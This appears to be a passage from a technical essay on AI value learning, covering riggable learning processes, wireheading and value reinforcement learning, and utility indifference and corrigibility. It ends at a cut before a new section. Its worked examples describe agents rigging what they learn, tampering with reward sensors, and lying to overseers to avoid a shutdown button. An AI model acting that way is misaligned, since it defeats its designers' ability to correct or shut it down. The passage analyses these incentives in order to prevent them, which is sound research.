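Here the credences inside the average are also conditional on $h$. The agent supposes throughout that $h$ is true and works out what it expects to conclude about $u$ if it takes action $a$. This expectation must not depend on $a$. If $h$ is a tautology, this is the original constraint.

If an agent knows the source would say "hard", it knows that asking when death is easy will leave it with credence 0 in $u_d$. The conditional constraint then requires its credence in $u_d$, given that death is easy, to be 0 even if it doesn't ask. The same goes for cake. The agent will therefore make one of whichever is hard whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

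In 2014 Armstrong had worded the constraint slightly differently. He required that no choice of action change the agent's expected credence in any statement built, with "and", "or" and "not", from claims about which utility function is correct and claims about events that don't depend on the agent's action. "Either cake is hard and cake is good, or death is hard and death is good" is one such statement, and in the mixed case asking would raise the agent's credence in it from 0.5 to 1. He felt that this condition was sufficient, but remarked that he had felt the same about the original constraint.

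The 2015 version covers any fact $h$, which is too broad if taken literally. The earlier agent that has no idea what its programmer will say provides a counterexample when $h$ is "the agent never hears the word 'cake' from its programmer". If the agent asks and $h$ is true, the programmer must have said "death", so the agent's credence in $u_c$ is 0. If it doesn't ask, $h$ is automatically true and gives it no information, so its credence stays at 0.5. The equation fails because whether $h$ is true depends partly on whether the agent asks, even though this agent is doing nothing wrong and is willing to ask. Limiting $h$ to facts that don't depend on the agent's action, as the 2014 wording did, removes this counterexample. Armstrong says in a note that the facts the equation covers may need to be restricted.

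He is also unsure whether the constraint is too strong to be useful, and he doesn't know how to build an agent that obeys it. One idea is to start with rough probabilities for the value and factual claims, then adjust them until the equations hold. But he can't say whether this would work in general, or whether a few extreme values would distort the result.

Designers may not want perfect neutrality. Armstrong thinks it may be wise to build an agent that actively seeks out its values, at least early on, when it has most to learn. Such an agent gains something extra by learning, so it also has a reason to avoid unlearning. It might avoid the next person it met if it expected that person to contradict what earlier people had told it. Armstrong hopes that designers who start from the constrained agent could at least calculate how much avoidance a given incentive to learn would cause.

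## Extending the constraint to whole courses of action

Armstrong's 2015 constraint applies to one action at a time, but what an agent concludes also depends on what it does next. Suppose a child will follow the career recommended by the last parent it spoke to, and thinks each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. If it asks only the mother, it will become a banker with probability 0.5. If it plans to stop when she says "banker" but go on to the father when she says "doctor", that probability rises to 0.75. Whether the first question shifts the child's expected conclusion therefore depends on the rest of the plan, which the 2015 equation covers only through whatever forecast of the agent's later behaviour $P(w\mid e,a)$ contains.

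Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, compared whole policies instead. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible history, so "ask the mother, then ask the father only if she says doctor" is a single policy. They considered agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it, whereas most designs separate the two stages.

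### Histories, policies and environments

The agent and its environment take turns. On each turn the agent picks an action from a finite list and receives an observation from another finite list, and after $n$ turns the interaction ends. The record so far is the history, $h_m=a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_mo_m$, and a history of all $n$ turns is complete. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The probability of a whole history is the product of these:

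$$P(h_m\mid \pi,\mu)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(a_i\mid h_{i-1},\pi)\,P(o_i\mid h_{i-1}a_i,\mu)$$

The agent chooses the policy but doesn't know the environment. It starts with a prior $\xi$, which gives each possible environment a probability, then conditions on its history.

Utility functions score complete histories. (Armstrong and colleagues call them reward functions.) The learning process $\rho$ is the rule that turns a complete history into credences in utility functions, written $P(u\mid h_n,\rho)$. These credences do the job that $P(C(u)\mid w)$ did in the 2015 choice rule, with a complete history in place of a possible world. The agent knows $\rho$ and $\xi$, and it picks the policy with the highest value of

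$$V(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid \pi,\xi)\sum_u P(u\mid h_n,\rho)\,u(h_n)$$

This agent scores each history by the credences it would hold at the end, so it avoids the naive agent's mistake in Cake or Death, but it can still have the sophisticated agent's problem.

The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The child has one turn, in which it can ask its mother or its father, and the parent answers "banker" or "doctor". The answer makes the child certain of either $u_B$, the banker's utility function, or $u_D$, the doctor's. Banking is the easier way to score points, so $u_B$ gives 10 to every history and $u_D$ gives 1. There are four possible environments, one for each combination of answers the two parents would give if asked.

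Almost any rule counts as a learning process under this definition, even one that lets the agent write down its own goal and then read it back. A post introducing the paper, *learning and manipulating learning*, acknowledges that it might make more sense to reserve the word "learning" for better-behaved rules. It uses the word broadly because people would ordinarily call "ask your programmer" a learning process, and that rule can be manipulated too.

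### Riggable and unriggable learning

After a complete history, the agent's credences define an average utility function,

$$e_\rho(h_n)=\sum_u P(u\mid h_n,\rho)\,u$$

If the child finished with even credences, this would be $\tfrac12u_B+\tfrac12u_D$, which gives every history 5.5 points. Before the interaction is over, the agent can work out which average function it expects to finish with under a given policy. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable for the prior $\xi$ if, from every history $h_m$, the expected function

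$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise the process is riggable.

Checking the constraint before the first action is enough, provided the check covers every policy. If the agent could steer its conclusion from some later point that it might reach, two policies that differed only after that point would already have different expected functions at the start. The child who lets the last answer count fails the check because asking only the mother gives an expected function of $\tfrac12u_B+\tfrac12u_D$, while also asking the father after an unwelcome answer gives $\tfrac34u_B+\tfrac14u_D$.

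In the one-question version, suppose the child thinks the mother will say "banker" with probability $m$ and the father with probability $f$. Asking the mother gives an expected utility function of $mu_B+(1-m)u_D$, and asking the father gives $fu_B+(1-f)u_D$. The process is unriggable exactly when $m=f$. If all four environments are equally likely, $m$ and $f are both one half, so the child can't change the expected utility function by choosing which parent to ask. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can pick its utility function by picking a parent, and Armstrong and colleagues remark that it isn't really learning.

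The rule "do as the parent says" is the same in both cases, so designers can't tell whether it's riggable without also knowing what the agent believes about the parents. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, and conclude that designers would have to settle a great deal in advance.

*Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. It could ask a guard at random straight away and take the answer as the truth. Or it could first work out which guard is truthful, and accept that guard's answer once it is sure enough. The second method is riggable, even though it seems much better. Suppose the agent needs to be 99% sure which guard is truthful before an answer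 counts, and has reached 98%. If it expects that guard to say "cake", and death would be easier to maximise, it can stop investigating. If it is powerful enough, it can force the guard to say "death" before letting itself become sure. The agent can't rig the first method in these ways, because chance picks the guard and the first answer is final. But that guard may be the liar, so being unriggable doesn't make a process a good way to find out what people want.

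Unriggability extends the original conservation of expected ethics to policies, but it is slightly weaker. It fixes the expected utility function, which fixes the credences only if no candidate is a mixture of others. Suppose the child has a third candidate, a mixed career with utility function $\tfrac12u_B+\tfrac12u_D$. An action that moved the child from certainty in the mixed career to an even chance of banking or medicine would change its credences in all three candidates but not the expected function. Unriggability permits this action, and the agent's choices are the same in either state because it scores a finished history only by its average utility function. With two different candidates, as in the paper's version, the expected function determines the credences, so unriggability is no weaker than the original condition.

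Only the original constraint carries over to whole courses of action, though, not the conditional one. The expected function is an average over every environment the agent thinks possible, and that average can stay the same even if the agent's choice matters a good deal within each environment.

### The expected utility function as a martingale

In Armstrong's original equation, the agent's present credence was an awkward basis for comparison because it depended on what the agent planned to do. In an unriggable process, it doesn't, and every policy leads to the same expected utility function. We can therefore define $e_\rho(h_m)$, the agent's average utility function partway through the process, as that shared function. In a riggable process, the expected function depends on the policy, so we must specify the policy first.

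For any next action $a$, it then follows that

$$e_\rho(h_m)=\sum_o P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_mao)$$

The agent's present function equals the average of the functions it might have after the next observation. This makes it a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. She can vary her stakes and stop whenever she likes, but no system of play over a fixed number of rounds changes her expected final fortune.

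An example in *learning and manipulating learning* shows the difference between learning and rigging. Someone has tossed a coin that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent's utility function depends on how the coin landed. Looking would make the agent certain of one function or the other with equal probability, so its expected credence in each is 0.5, the same as if it didn't look. If the agent can also turn the coin over, the process becomes riggable, because the agent can choose heads to be sure of the first function or tails to be sure of the second.

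The martingale property also limits how likely an agent is to talk itself into something. Let its present credence in $u_B$ be $p$, and suppose it wants to raise this to at least $q$. It can choose its questions in any order, react to each answer, and stop as soon as its credence reaches $q$. When it finishes, its credence will be at least $q$ if it succeeded and at least 0 if it didn't. Since the average must still be $p$,

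$$p\ \ge\ q\cdot P(\text{credence reaches } q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\text{credence reaches } q)\ \le\ \frac{p}{q}$$

This bound is a case of Ville's inequality. An agent whose credence starts at 0.2 can get to 0.8 with probability at most 0.25, and the probability is that high only if its credence falls to 0 in the other 75% of cases. A child whose mother is certain to say "banker" can get to 1 every time, because that child's learning process is riggable and the bound doesn't apply.

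For ordinary hypotheses, statisticians have long worried about investigators who keep collecting data until they get the result they want. In 1996, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld gave simple conditions under which a Bayesian investigator can't be sure of "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in this way. Their result depends on countable additivity, the requirement that probabilities add up properly even over an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities. They used an improper prior, one whose total isn't finite, to show that without countable additivity the investigator can sometimes be sure of success. An agent with finitely many turns, actions and observations doesn't face that difficulty.

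They also considered an onlooker who accepts the investigator's statistical model but starts from a different prior. The bound $p/q$ applies to the agent's own expectations, and the onlooker's may differ. Suppose the agent believes a hypothesis of fact to degree 0.2. By its own reckoning, its credence has at most a 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 chance of reaching 0.8, and the hypothesis is false in at most a fifth of those cases. The probability of reaching 0.8 with the hypothesis false is therefore at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The agent gives the hypothesis a 0.8 chance of being false, so an onlooker who knows that it's false, and accepts the agent's view of how likely each piece of evidence is, should expect the agent to be misled this far at most 0.05/0.8 of the time, or one time in sixteen. An onlooker who knows that it's true may expect the agent to reach 0.8 every time.

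If only what a parent happens to say makes banking the right career, the one-in-sixteen figure has no counterpart for the child, but the bound on the child's credence in $u_B$ still holds.

The bound also lets the agent choose how much and how fast it learns. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which analyzes agents that interfere with the source of their rewards, points out that an agent may still use undesirable means to speed up its learning even if it can't affect the expected result.

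### Giving up points on every utility function

A riggable agent can gain by steering what it learns, so it may also accept a penalty to do so. Armstrong and colleagues return to the child whose mother is sure to say "banker" and whose father is sure to say "doctor", and add a 1-point penalty under both utility functions for asking the mother.

| The child asks | Score under $u_B$ | Score under $u_D$ | Function it ends up with | Score it counts |
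|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its mother | 9 | 0 | $u_B$ | 9 |
| Its father | 10 | 1 | $u_D$ | 1 |

The child asks its mother because 9 is more than 1. Yet whichever career is the right one, it would have scored one point more by asking its father. The child knows beforehand that it will lose on both functions, so it isn't trading one off against the other. It accepts the loss because asking the mother changes which function determines its score.

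Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every history that could follow from the first scores lower than every history that could follow from the second, on every utility function the learning process might arrive at. This condition is strict enough that taking a bad gamble doesn't meet it, because the gamble might have turned out well on at least one of the functions.

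The child doesn't need to be certain of the parents' answers for this to happen. If it thinks the mother would say "banker" with probability $m$ and the father with probability $f$, asking her is worth $9m$ after the penalty and asking him is worth $9f+1$, so it asks her whenever $m-f$ is more than one ninth. With probabilities of 0.6 for the mother and 0.4 for the father, it expects 5.4 from her and 4.6 from him, so it asks her and takes the penalty. It is still certain to lose that point, even though it no longer knows what she will say.

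The largest penalty the child will accept is $9(m-f)$ points, so it shrinks as the gap narrows. At a gap of 0.05, the child would give up at most 0.45 points. This bears on the paper's closing suggestion that researchers might look for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify at run time. In the child's case, a small departure from the constraint does harm only in proportion to its size. But the factor of 9 is the difference between the two careers' scores, so if banking scored 1,000, the child would accept a penalty of almost 50 points at a gap of 0.05.

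Like the child with the cookie, this agent is coherent. It behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with one fixed utility function, which gives 9 to the history in which the mother says "banker" and 1 to the history in which the father says "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues note that we can't tell from such a combined function whether the learning process behind it is riggable. They therefore object to the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour.

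### Two results about sacrifice

Armstrong and colleagues prove (Proposition 6) that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows the policy with the highest value. The proof is short when there are two candidate functions.

Suppose the best policy, $\pi^*$, did sacrifice reward with certainty to some other policy $\pi$. Then, under $u_B$, the worst score possible with $\pi$ is higher than the best score possible with $\pi^*$. Pick a number $g_B$ between the two, and pick $g_D$ in the same way for $u_D$. (In the table above, 9.5 and 0.5 would do.) Each history that could follow from $\pi$ scores more than $g_B$ under the first function and more than $g_D$ under the second. Whatever credences the agent holds at the end of that history, it therefore counts a score above the matching mixture of $g_B$ and $g_D$. Let $p$ be the credence in $u_B$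 that it expects to finish with. Averaging over histories gives

$$V(\pi)\;>\;p\,g_B+(1-p)\,g_D\;>\;V(\pi^*)$$

The second inequality holds by the same argument, applied to the histories that could follow from $\pi^*$. The proof needs unriggability to use the same $p$ for both policies. $V(\pi)$ is then higher than $V(\pi^*)$, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The contradiction doesn't arise for the child who asks its mother, because its $p$ is 1 if it asks her and 0 if it asks its father.

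The second result, Theorem 7, runs in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its utility functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Some agents with riggable processes sacrifice nothing. Without the penalty, for example, the child still steers itself towards banking, but it loses nothing on either function by asking its mother.

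A relabelling leaves the learning process as it is and swaps the utility functions for others. Wherever the agent would have ended up with $u_B$, it now ends up with whatever function has taken the place of $u_B$. The swap must also respect mixtures, so that a half-and-half mixture of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. In the child's case, the proof's relabelling looks like this:

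| Utility function after relabelling | Score if the child asks its mother | Score if it asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for $u_B$ | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for $u_D$ | −1 | 0 |

If the child asks its mother, it ends up with the first function and scores 1. If it asks its father, it ends up with the second and scores 0. So it asks its mother, even though both functions give 1 more point for asking its father.

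For a longer interaction, the proof uses the last point at which the agent can still rig the process. Two actions available there, $a$ and $a'$, must lead to different expected utility functions, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change either expectation. The relabelling makes every replacement function give a score exactly 1 lower after $a$ than after $a'$, and 0 for any history that involves neither. It also makes the expected function after $a$ give 1 for having taken $a$, and the expected function after $a'$ give 0 for having taken $a'$. The agent then does best by getting to that point and taking $a$, but whichever function it ends up with, it would have scored 1 more on that function by taking $a'$. With many candidates, the proof may have to give several of them the same replacement. The converse is quick, because a relabelling can't make an unriggable process riggable, and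 Proposition 6 then rules out any sacrifice.

The theorem resembles a Dutch book argument, which shows that a person whose credences break the laws of probability will accept some set of bets that is sure to lose. She may never meet a bookmaker who offers those bets. Similarly, the relabelled functions may be nothing like what anyone would want an agent to pursue, so the theorem doesn't establish how often a riggable agent would do real damage. But it does mean that designers can't guarantee a riggable process is safe for every possible set of utility functions, and they would want that guarantee if the agent is going to learn those functions later. The child's penalty of 1 point shows that the loss can also occur in an ordinary situation.

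### A robot between its parents

Armstrong and colleagues also turned the example into a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. A pile of money is directly north of the agent, and a stethoscope is directly south. Entering the money square scores 10 under $u_B$, and entering the stethoscope square scores 1 under $u_D$. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the score under both functions. The episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

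The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer it gets is final. Unlike the child in the simpler example, it can also go for the money or the stethoscope without asking anyone. If it does, its credences stay at one half each.

The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how many points each action will eventually bring in each situation. There are 36 situations, because the agent can be in any of 12 squares and can be sure of $u_B$, sure of $u_D$, or undecided. The agent made a random move a tenth of the time to keep exploring, and each episode lasted at most ten steps. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up. For comparison, they trained a second agent whose utility function is whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. They treated that function as the correct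 one.

In the first run, both agents know that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". In the second, both know that either parent will say "doctor".

| What the parents would say | Agent | What it learns to do | Score it expects | Score on the correct function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Standard | Visit the mother, return, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
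| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Comparison | Take the money at once | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Standard | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Both "doctor" | Comparison | Take the stethoscope at once | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first run, the standard agent takes five turns to reach the money, which the comparison agent reaches in one, because it first asks the mother a question whose answer it already knows. If it took the money without asking, it would count only half of the 10 points, because its credence in $u_B$ rises to 1 only if its history contains her answer. The detour is another certain sacrifice, since going straight to the money would score 9.9 instead of 9.5 under $u_B$, and −0.1 instead of −0.5 under $u_D$. The loss is small only because the mother is close by. The undecided agent expects 4.9 from the money, so at 0.1 a turn, and with no limit on the length of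 an episode, it would gain by walking for up to 50 turns to hear her say "banker".

The second run is the sophisticated version of Cake or Death on a board. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would take three turns and score 0.7. Staying undecided and taking the money has an expected score of 4.9, so the agent avoids both parents. By the correct function, it has used a turn and achieved nothing, when it could have scored 0.9 by moving one square south.

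The parents agree in this run, so choosing between them can't rig anything. The process is riggable because the agent can stay silent, and silence leaves it at one half when any question would take it to $u_D$. As in Cake or Death, designers could repair this by having the agent start out certain of $u_D$. No starting credence would repair the first run, where the two parents would take the agent to opposite conclusions. (Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic method that makes any riggable process unriggable, at the price of changing the utility functions themselves.)

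All these scores can be worked out by hand, so the runs mainly show that a standard training method finds the policies the theory predicts, rather than test the theory. The agent learned to avoid its parents because doing so scored better, without anyone programming it to.

A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post about the same problem, thought it felt wrong for the agent to know how it will update after each possible action. The commenter gave the example of an agent that gives a person heroin without asking, although asking would be best. The commenter suggested that the agent choose each action using its current estimate of the utility function, and revise the estimate only after seeing the result.

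On the gridworld, this remedy would turn the sophisticated agent back into the naive one. It would stop the agent from asking the pointless question, but not from refusing to ask. An undecided agent that judged everything by its present credences would expect 4.9 from taking the money at once and 4.5 from visiting the mother first. It would therefore go straight to the money in both runs, scoring 9.9 in the first and −0.1 in the second.

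## Three ways to make an agent obey the constraint

The child who can choose its career by choosing a parent gains from doing so, and will keep doing it unless its designers intervene. They could limit which actions it may take, compensate it for whatever it loses when its values change, or alter the utility functions it ends up with. Researchers have worked out a version of each approach.

### Permitting only actions that leave the evidence intact

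*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to maximize a number called its reward. People can easily control such an agent by rewarding it in proportion to how satisfied they are. But a capable enough chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing could alter its own sensor to always report 1, which researchers call wireheading.

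Value reinforcement learning treats the reward as evidence about the correct utility function instead of as the goal. The agent's action $a$ leads to a state of the world $s$. A principal, the person or program judging the result, scores $s$ using the correct utility function. The agent sees only the reward $r$ that its sensor reports, which may differ from the principal's score if the agent has tampered with the sensor.

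The agent has two separate beliefs about rewards. $B(r\mid s)$ is its probability that the sensor will report $r$ in state $s$. $P(r\mid s)$ is its probability that the correct utility function gives $s$ the score $r$, which follows from its credences in the candidate functions:

$$P(r\mid s)=\sum_u P(u)\,[u(s)=r]$$

Here $P(u)$ is the agent's credence that $u$ is correct, and the bracket is 1 if $u$ gives $s$ the score $r$ and 0 otherwise. The two beliefs should agree if the sensor works. They differ if the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, because the agent can then be sure of seeing a 1 while having no idea what the principal thinks of the state.

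Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if $B(r\mid s)=P(r\mid s)$ for every reward and every state the action might lead to. They call such actions consistency-preserving. To apply this rule, the designers only need to be able to query the two probabilities. They don't have to list the movements that would interfere with the sensor, or find out whether the agent thinks it has interfered, which would be hard if it represents the world in a neural network that nobody can read.

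After seeing $r$ in state $s$, the agent updates by Bayes' rule as though the sensor were accurate:

$$P(u\mid s,r)=\frac{P(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{P(r\mid s)}$$

Lemma 13 of the paper establishes that a consistency-preserving action never changes the credence the agent expects to finish with. For any state $s$ that such an action might lead to,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,P(u\mid s,r)&=\sum_r P(r\mid s)\,\frac{P(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{P(r\mid s)}\\
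&=P(u)\sum_r [u(s)=r]\\
&=P(u)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line replaces $B(r\mid s)$ with $P(r\mid s)$, which the restriction permits. The probabilities $P(r\mid s)$ then cancel, and the last sum is 1 because $u$ gives each state exactly one score. The converse also holds. Each candidate $u$ fits only one reward in $s$, so the left-hand side has a single non-zero term, which equals $P(u)$ only if the two beliefs agree about that reward. So in this setting, the restriction permits exactly the actions that conserve expected ethics in every state they might lead to.

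Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. A person should learn whether there is milk in the fridge by looking inside, not by deciding to open it. Wireheading is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

The agent scores actions by the credences it will have afterwards, as Armstrong's choice rule requires:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u P(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

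Without the restriction, this agent is no better than an ordinary reinforcement learner. Once it has seen $r$, the only candidates left are those that score the state at $r$, so the innermost sum is always $r$, and $V(a)$ is just the reward the agent expects to see. With the restriction in place, Lemma 13 lets us replace the average of $P(u\mid s,r)$ over rewards with $P(u)$, which gives Theorem 14:

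$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_u P(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent has nothing to gain by falsifying it.

In the paper's worked example, a chess agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and can set its sensor however it likes. It has two candidate functions:

| Utility function | Credence | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$, the correct one | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
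| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

An unrestricted agent loses on purpose and rigs the sensor to report 1. Only $u_2$ fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain of $u_2$ and scores the outcome as 1. The restriction forbids this because the agent assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a reward of 1 after a loss, yet is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1. The restricted agent may still lose with a working sensor, but the expected value of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position, which has a value of 0.

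Everitt and Hutter also list a sensor stuck at 0 among the permitted choices. Their definition permits it in the neutral position, where both functions predict 0, but not after a loss, where neither does. A sensor that swaps 1 and −1 passes the check after a loss only if the two functions are equally likely.

They also tested the idea on a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or 3. The agent could go to any state and had ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent was permitted to go only to states with a working sensor.

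### Where the restriction could fail

The proofs assume that the agent's two beliefs agree whenever the sensor works, which the designers must ensure. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out the credences $P(u)$ from the agent's predictions in a few states where the sensor is known to be sound. If the chess agent predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 after a loss, its credence in $u_1$ must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help, because both functions give it 0. With more candidate functions, the designers solve a set of linear equations, and in the toy model two well-chosen states were enough to recover the credences.

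The designers could instead start with the credences and derive the predictions, but they would then have to specify how the sensor distorts the reward in every state. If they could do that, they could have the agent maximise the principal's undistorted score. The toy model works this way, with the distortions written in, so it confirms that the check works when the agent predicts its sensor correctly, but not that a trained agent would do so.

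The agent also needs at least one permitted action, and the definition is so strict that there might be none. If every action carries a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor jams at 1, then every action could lead to a state in which the beliefs disagree, so none is permitted.

Everitt and Hutter ask whether it would be enough for the condition to hold on average over states. With a single action, this would remove the incentive to tamper, because $V(a)$ is the reward the agent expects to see, which depends only on the average probability of each reward. But the agent could still shift its credences. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world in state A or B, that $u_1$ gives 1 to A and 0 to B, and that $u_2$ does the reverse. An agent that gives equal credence to $u_1$ and $u_2$ expects to score 0.5. If it sets the sensor to report 1 in A and 0 in B, it will see each reward half the time,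 as it expected, so the averaged condition permits this. But both reports fit only $u_1$, so the agent will become certain of $u_1$ however the coin lands, although it still expects to score 0.5.

Requiring only that the agent's credences stay the same on average over states would be worse. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, it will become certain of $u_1$ in state A and of $u_2$ in state B, and score 1 either way, but its expected credence in each function will still be 0.5. Armstrong's mixed statements relied on the same difference between what holds on average and what holds given the facts.

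It would be better to average the size of the disagreement. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the agent's two beliefs put, on average, a fraction $\delta$ of their probability in different places. Since $V(a)$ is the expected reward, the agent can gain at most $2\delta$ from the difference. A limit on $\delta$ would let the agent act despite a one-in-a-million fault, but it would still rule out both ways of setting the sensor in the coin example, where $\delta$ is 0.5.

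The theorem is also limited to one action and one reward. The agent receives the reward after it has acted, so what it learns never guides a decision, and the formula in Theorem 14 is the one an agent with fixed credences would use. Everitt and Hutter list an extension to many steps as the first open problem. They point out that it isn't enough to give an agent the formula and update $P(u)$ between steps. Each version of the agent would then pursue a different mixture of functions and would try to stop its successors from learning, like the naive agent in Cake or Death.

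The theorem also doesn't help if one of the candidate functions assigns a high value to the tampering itself. For example, a function that scores each state by whatever the sensor reports gives the highest score to states where the sensor is stuck at 1. This function is consistent with every reward the agent could observe, so no evidence can count against it. Everitt and Hutter prove that the problem doesn't arise if no candidate's scores depend on the condition of the sensor, but the designers have to choose candidates that meet this requirement.

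Finally, the check relies on the agent's own predictions. If the agent hasn't noticed that its phrasing sways the person who answers, it will predict the answers a neutral question would get, and the leading question will pass the check. This would be an accident, since an agent can't be pursuing an effect it doesn't foresee. But the agent would still end up with the wrong values, and its designers couldn't use the theorem to detect the problem.

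### Paying the agent for a change of values

Compensation lets the agent influence its values but ensures that it gains nothing by doing so. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI system if it turned against people. The system could seize the detonator, but it would have no reason to do so if its utility function assigned the same value to being blown up as to carrying on.

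Armstrong made the explosion depend on a chance event. For each history leading up to the event, his method adjusts the utility of the worlds in which the charge goes off by subtracting their expected utility and adding that of the worlds in which it doesn't. This doesn't require anyone to understand the utility function. He recommended a quantum measurement as the chance event, partly because the agent might otherwise work out that one outcome was impossible, which would make the formula divide zero by zero.

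Armstrong adapted this to changes of value in his 2015 paper. The agent maximises an overall function $U$, made up of its current utility function $u$ and a constant $k$ left over from earlier changes. When a signal tells it to adopt $v$ instead, $U$ changes as follows:

$$u+k\ \longrightarrow\ v-E(v\mid u\to v)+E(u\mid u\to u)+k$$

The term $E(v\mid u\to v)$ is the score the agent expects under $v$ once it has switched, and $E(u\mid u\to u)$ is the score it would have expected under $u$ if something had blocked the signal. To make the second case well defined, the designers pass the signal through a chance process that almost never blocks it. *Proper value learning through indifference*, an informal account of the scheme, suggests a blocking probability of 1 in $10^{100}$.

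Suppose the agent expects 10 under its old values, $u$, and 4 under its new ones, $v$. It receives a constant of 6 when it switches, so its expected total is 10 whether or not it switches. If it prepared in advance so that it could score 8 under $v$, the constant would be 2. If it talked its designers into a different function under which it expected 50, the constant would be −40. The total stays at 10 in each case, so the agent does whatever is best under $u$ until the signal comes, and whatever is best under $v$ afterwards.

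It is easy to get the amount of compensation wrong. *Proper value learning through indifference* begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to a malaria charity and thinks that Oxfam does a tenth as much good per pound. She should be willing to switch to Oxfam if someone else gives the malaria charity £9. She judges both options by her present values. The first version of the formula also used only the agent's present values, subtracting what the agent would achieve under $u$ after the switch. If $v$ is $u$ minus 10 points, the agent would behave identically under either function, so it would receive no compensation. It would lose 10 points by switching and would therefore resist. If $v$ is $u$ plus 10, it would give up as much as 10 points to bring the switch about. Subtracting the expected value of $v$, rather than that of $u$, removes both incentives.

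*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved a similar result for an agent that gets a fixed score for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. If the score is too low, the agent will accept a loss to stop people pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

Suppose ordinary conduct scores 10 unless someone presses the button, which has a probability of 0.5. A lie lowers that 10 to 9 but cuts the probability of a press to 0.1. If shutting down scores 4, the expected score is 7 for honesty and 8.5 for lying. Lying scores higher than honesty whenever the shutdown score is below 7.75. A provocation that also lowers the 10 to 9, but raises the probability of a press to 0.9, scores higher than honesty whenever the shutdown score is above 10.25. The safe range for the shutdown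 score is therefore 7.75 to 10.25. It shrinks towards exactly 10 as the penalty for manipulation gets smaller, so the designers can set the shutdown score imprecisely only if that penalty is large.

The timing of the calculation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a robot that learns what a person wants while working with her. The paper considers giving the robot a reward on shutdown equal to what it would expect to receive once it has reached the button. The robot may still gain by avoiding the button or by turning itself into a robot without one, so the paper suggests basing the reward on what the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown.

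*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a more ordinary example. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults. It then works at the bar, where it gets 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the customers are adults, and the robot can tell by looking with two-thirds accuracy. Staff check 1% of the customers whose wristbands the robot got wrong, and it loses a point each time. The robot gives everyone a wristband because that earns 0.99 points per customer, while going by appearance earns about 0.50.

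Compensation at the end of the entrance stage cancels the points that the robot expects to earn at the bar, so only the penalties affect how it hands out wristbands. They average 1/300 of a point per customer if it goes by appearance and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it goes by appearance. It will still serve the minors it mistook for adults, because compensation changes its incentives but doesn't make it better at judging age.

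Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the correction isn't stable, since an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. They propose leaving a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the later points uncancelled. In the concert example, $\epsilon$ must be very small. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young adds 1/300 of a point to the expected penalties and 297/300 to the expected bar takings, so the robot goes back to giving everyone a wristband once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/297, or about 0.3%.

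### What an indifferent agent neglects

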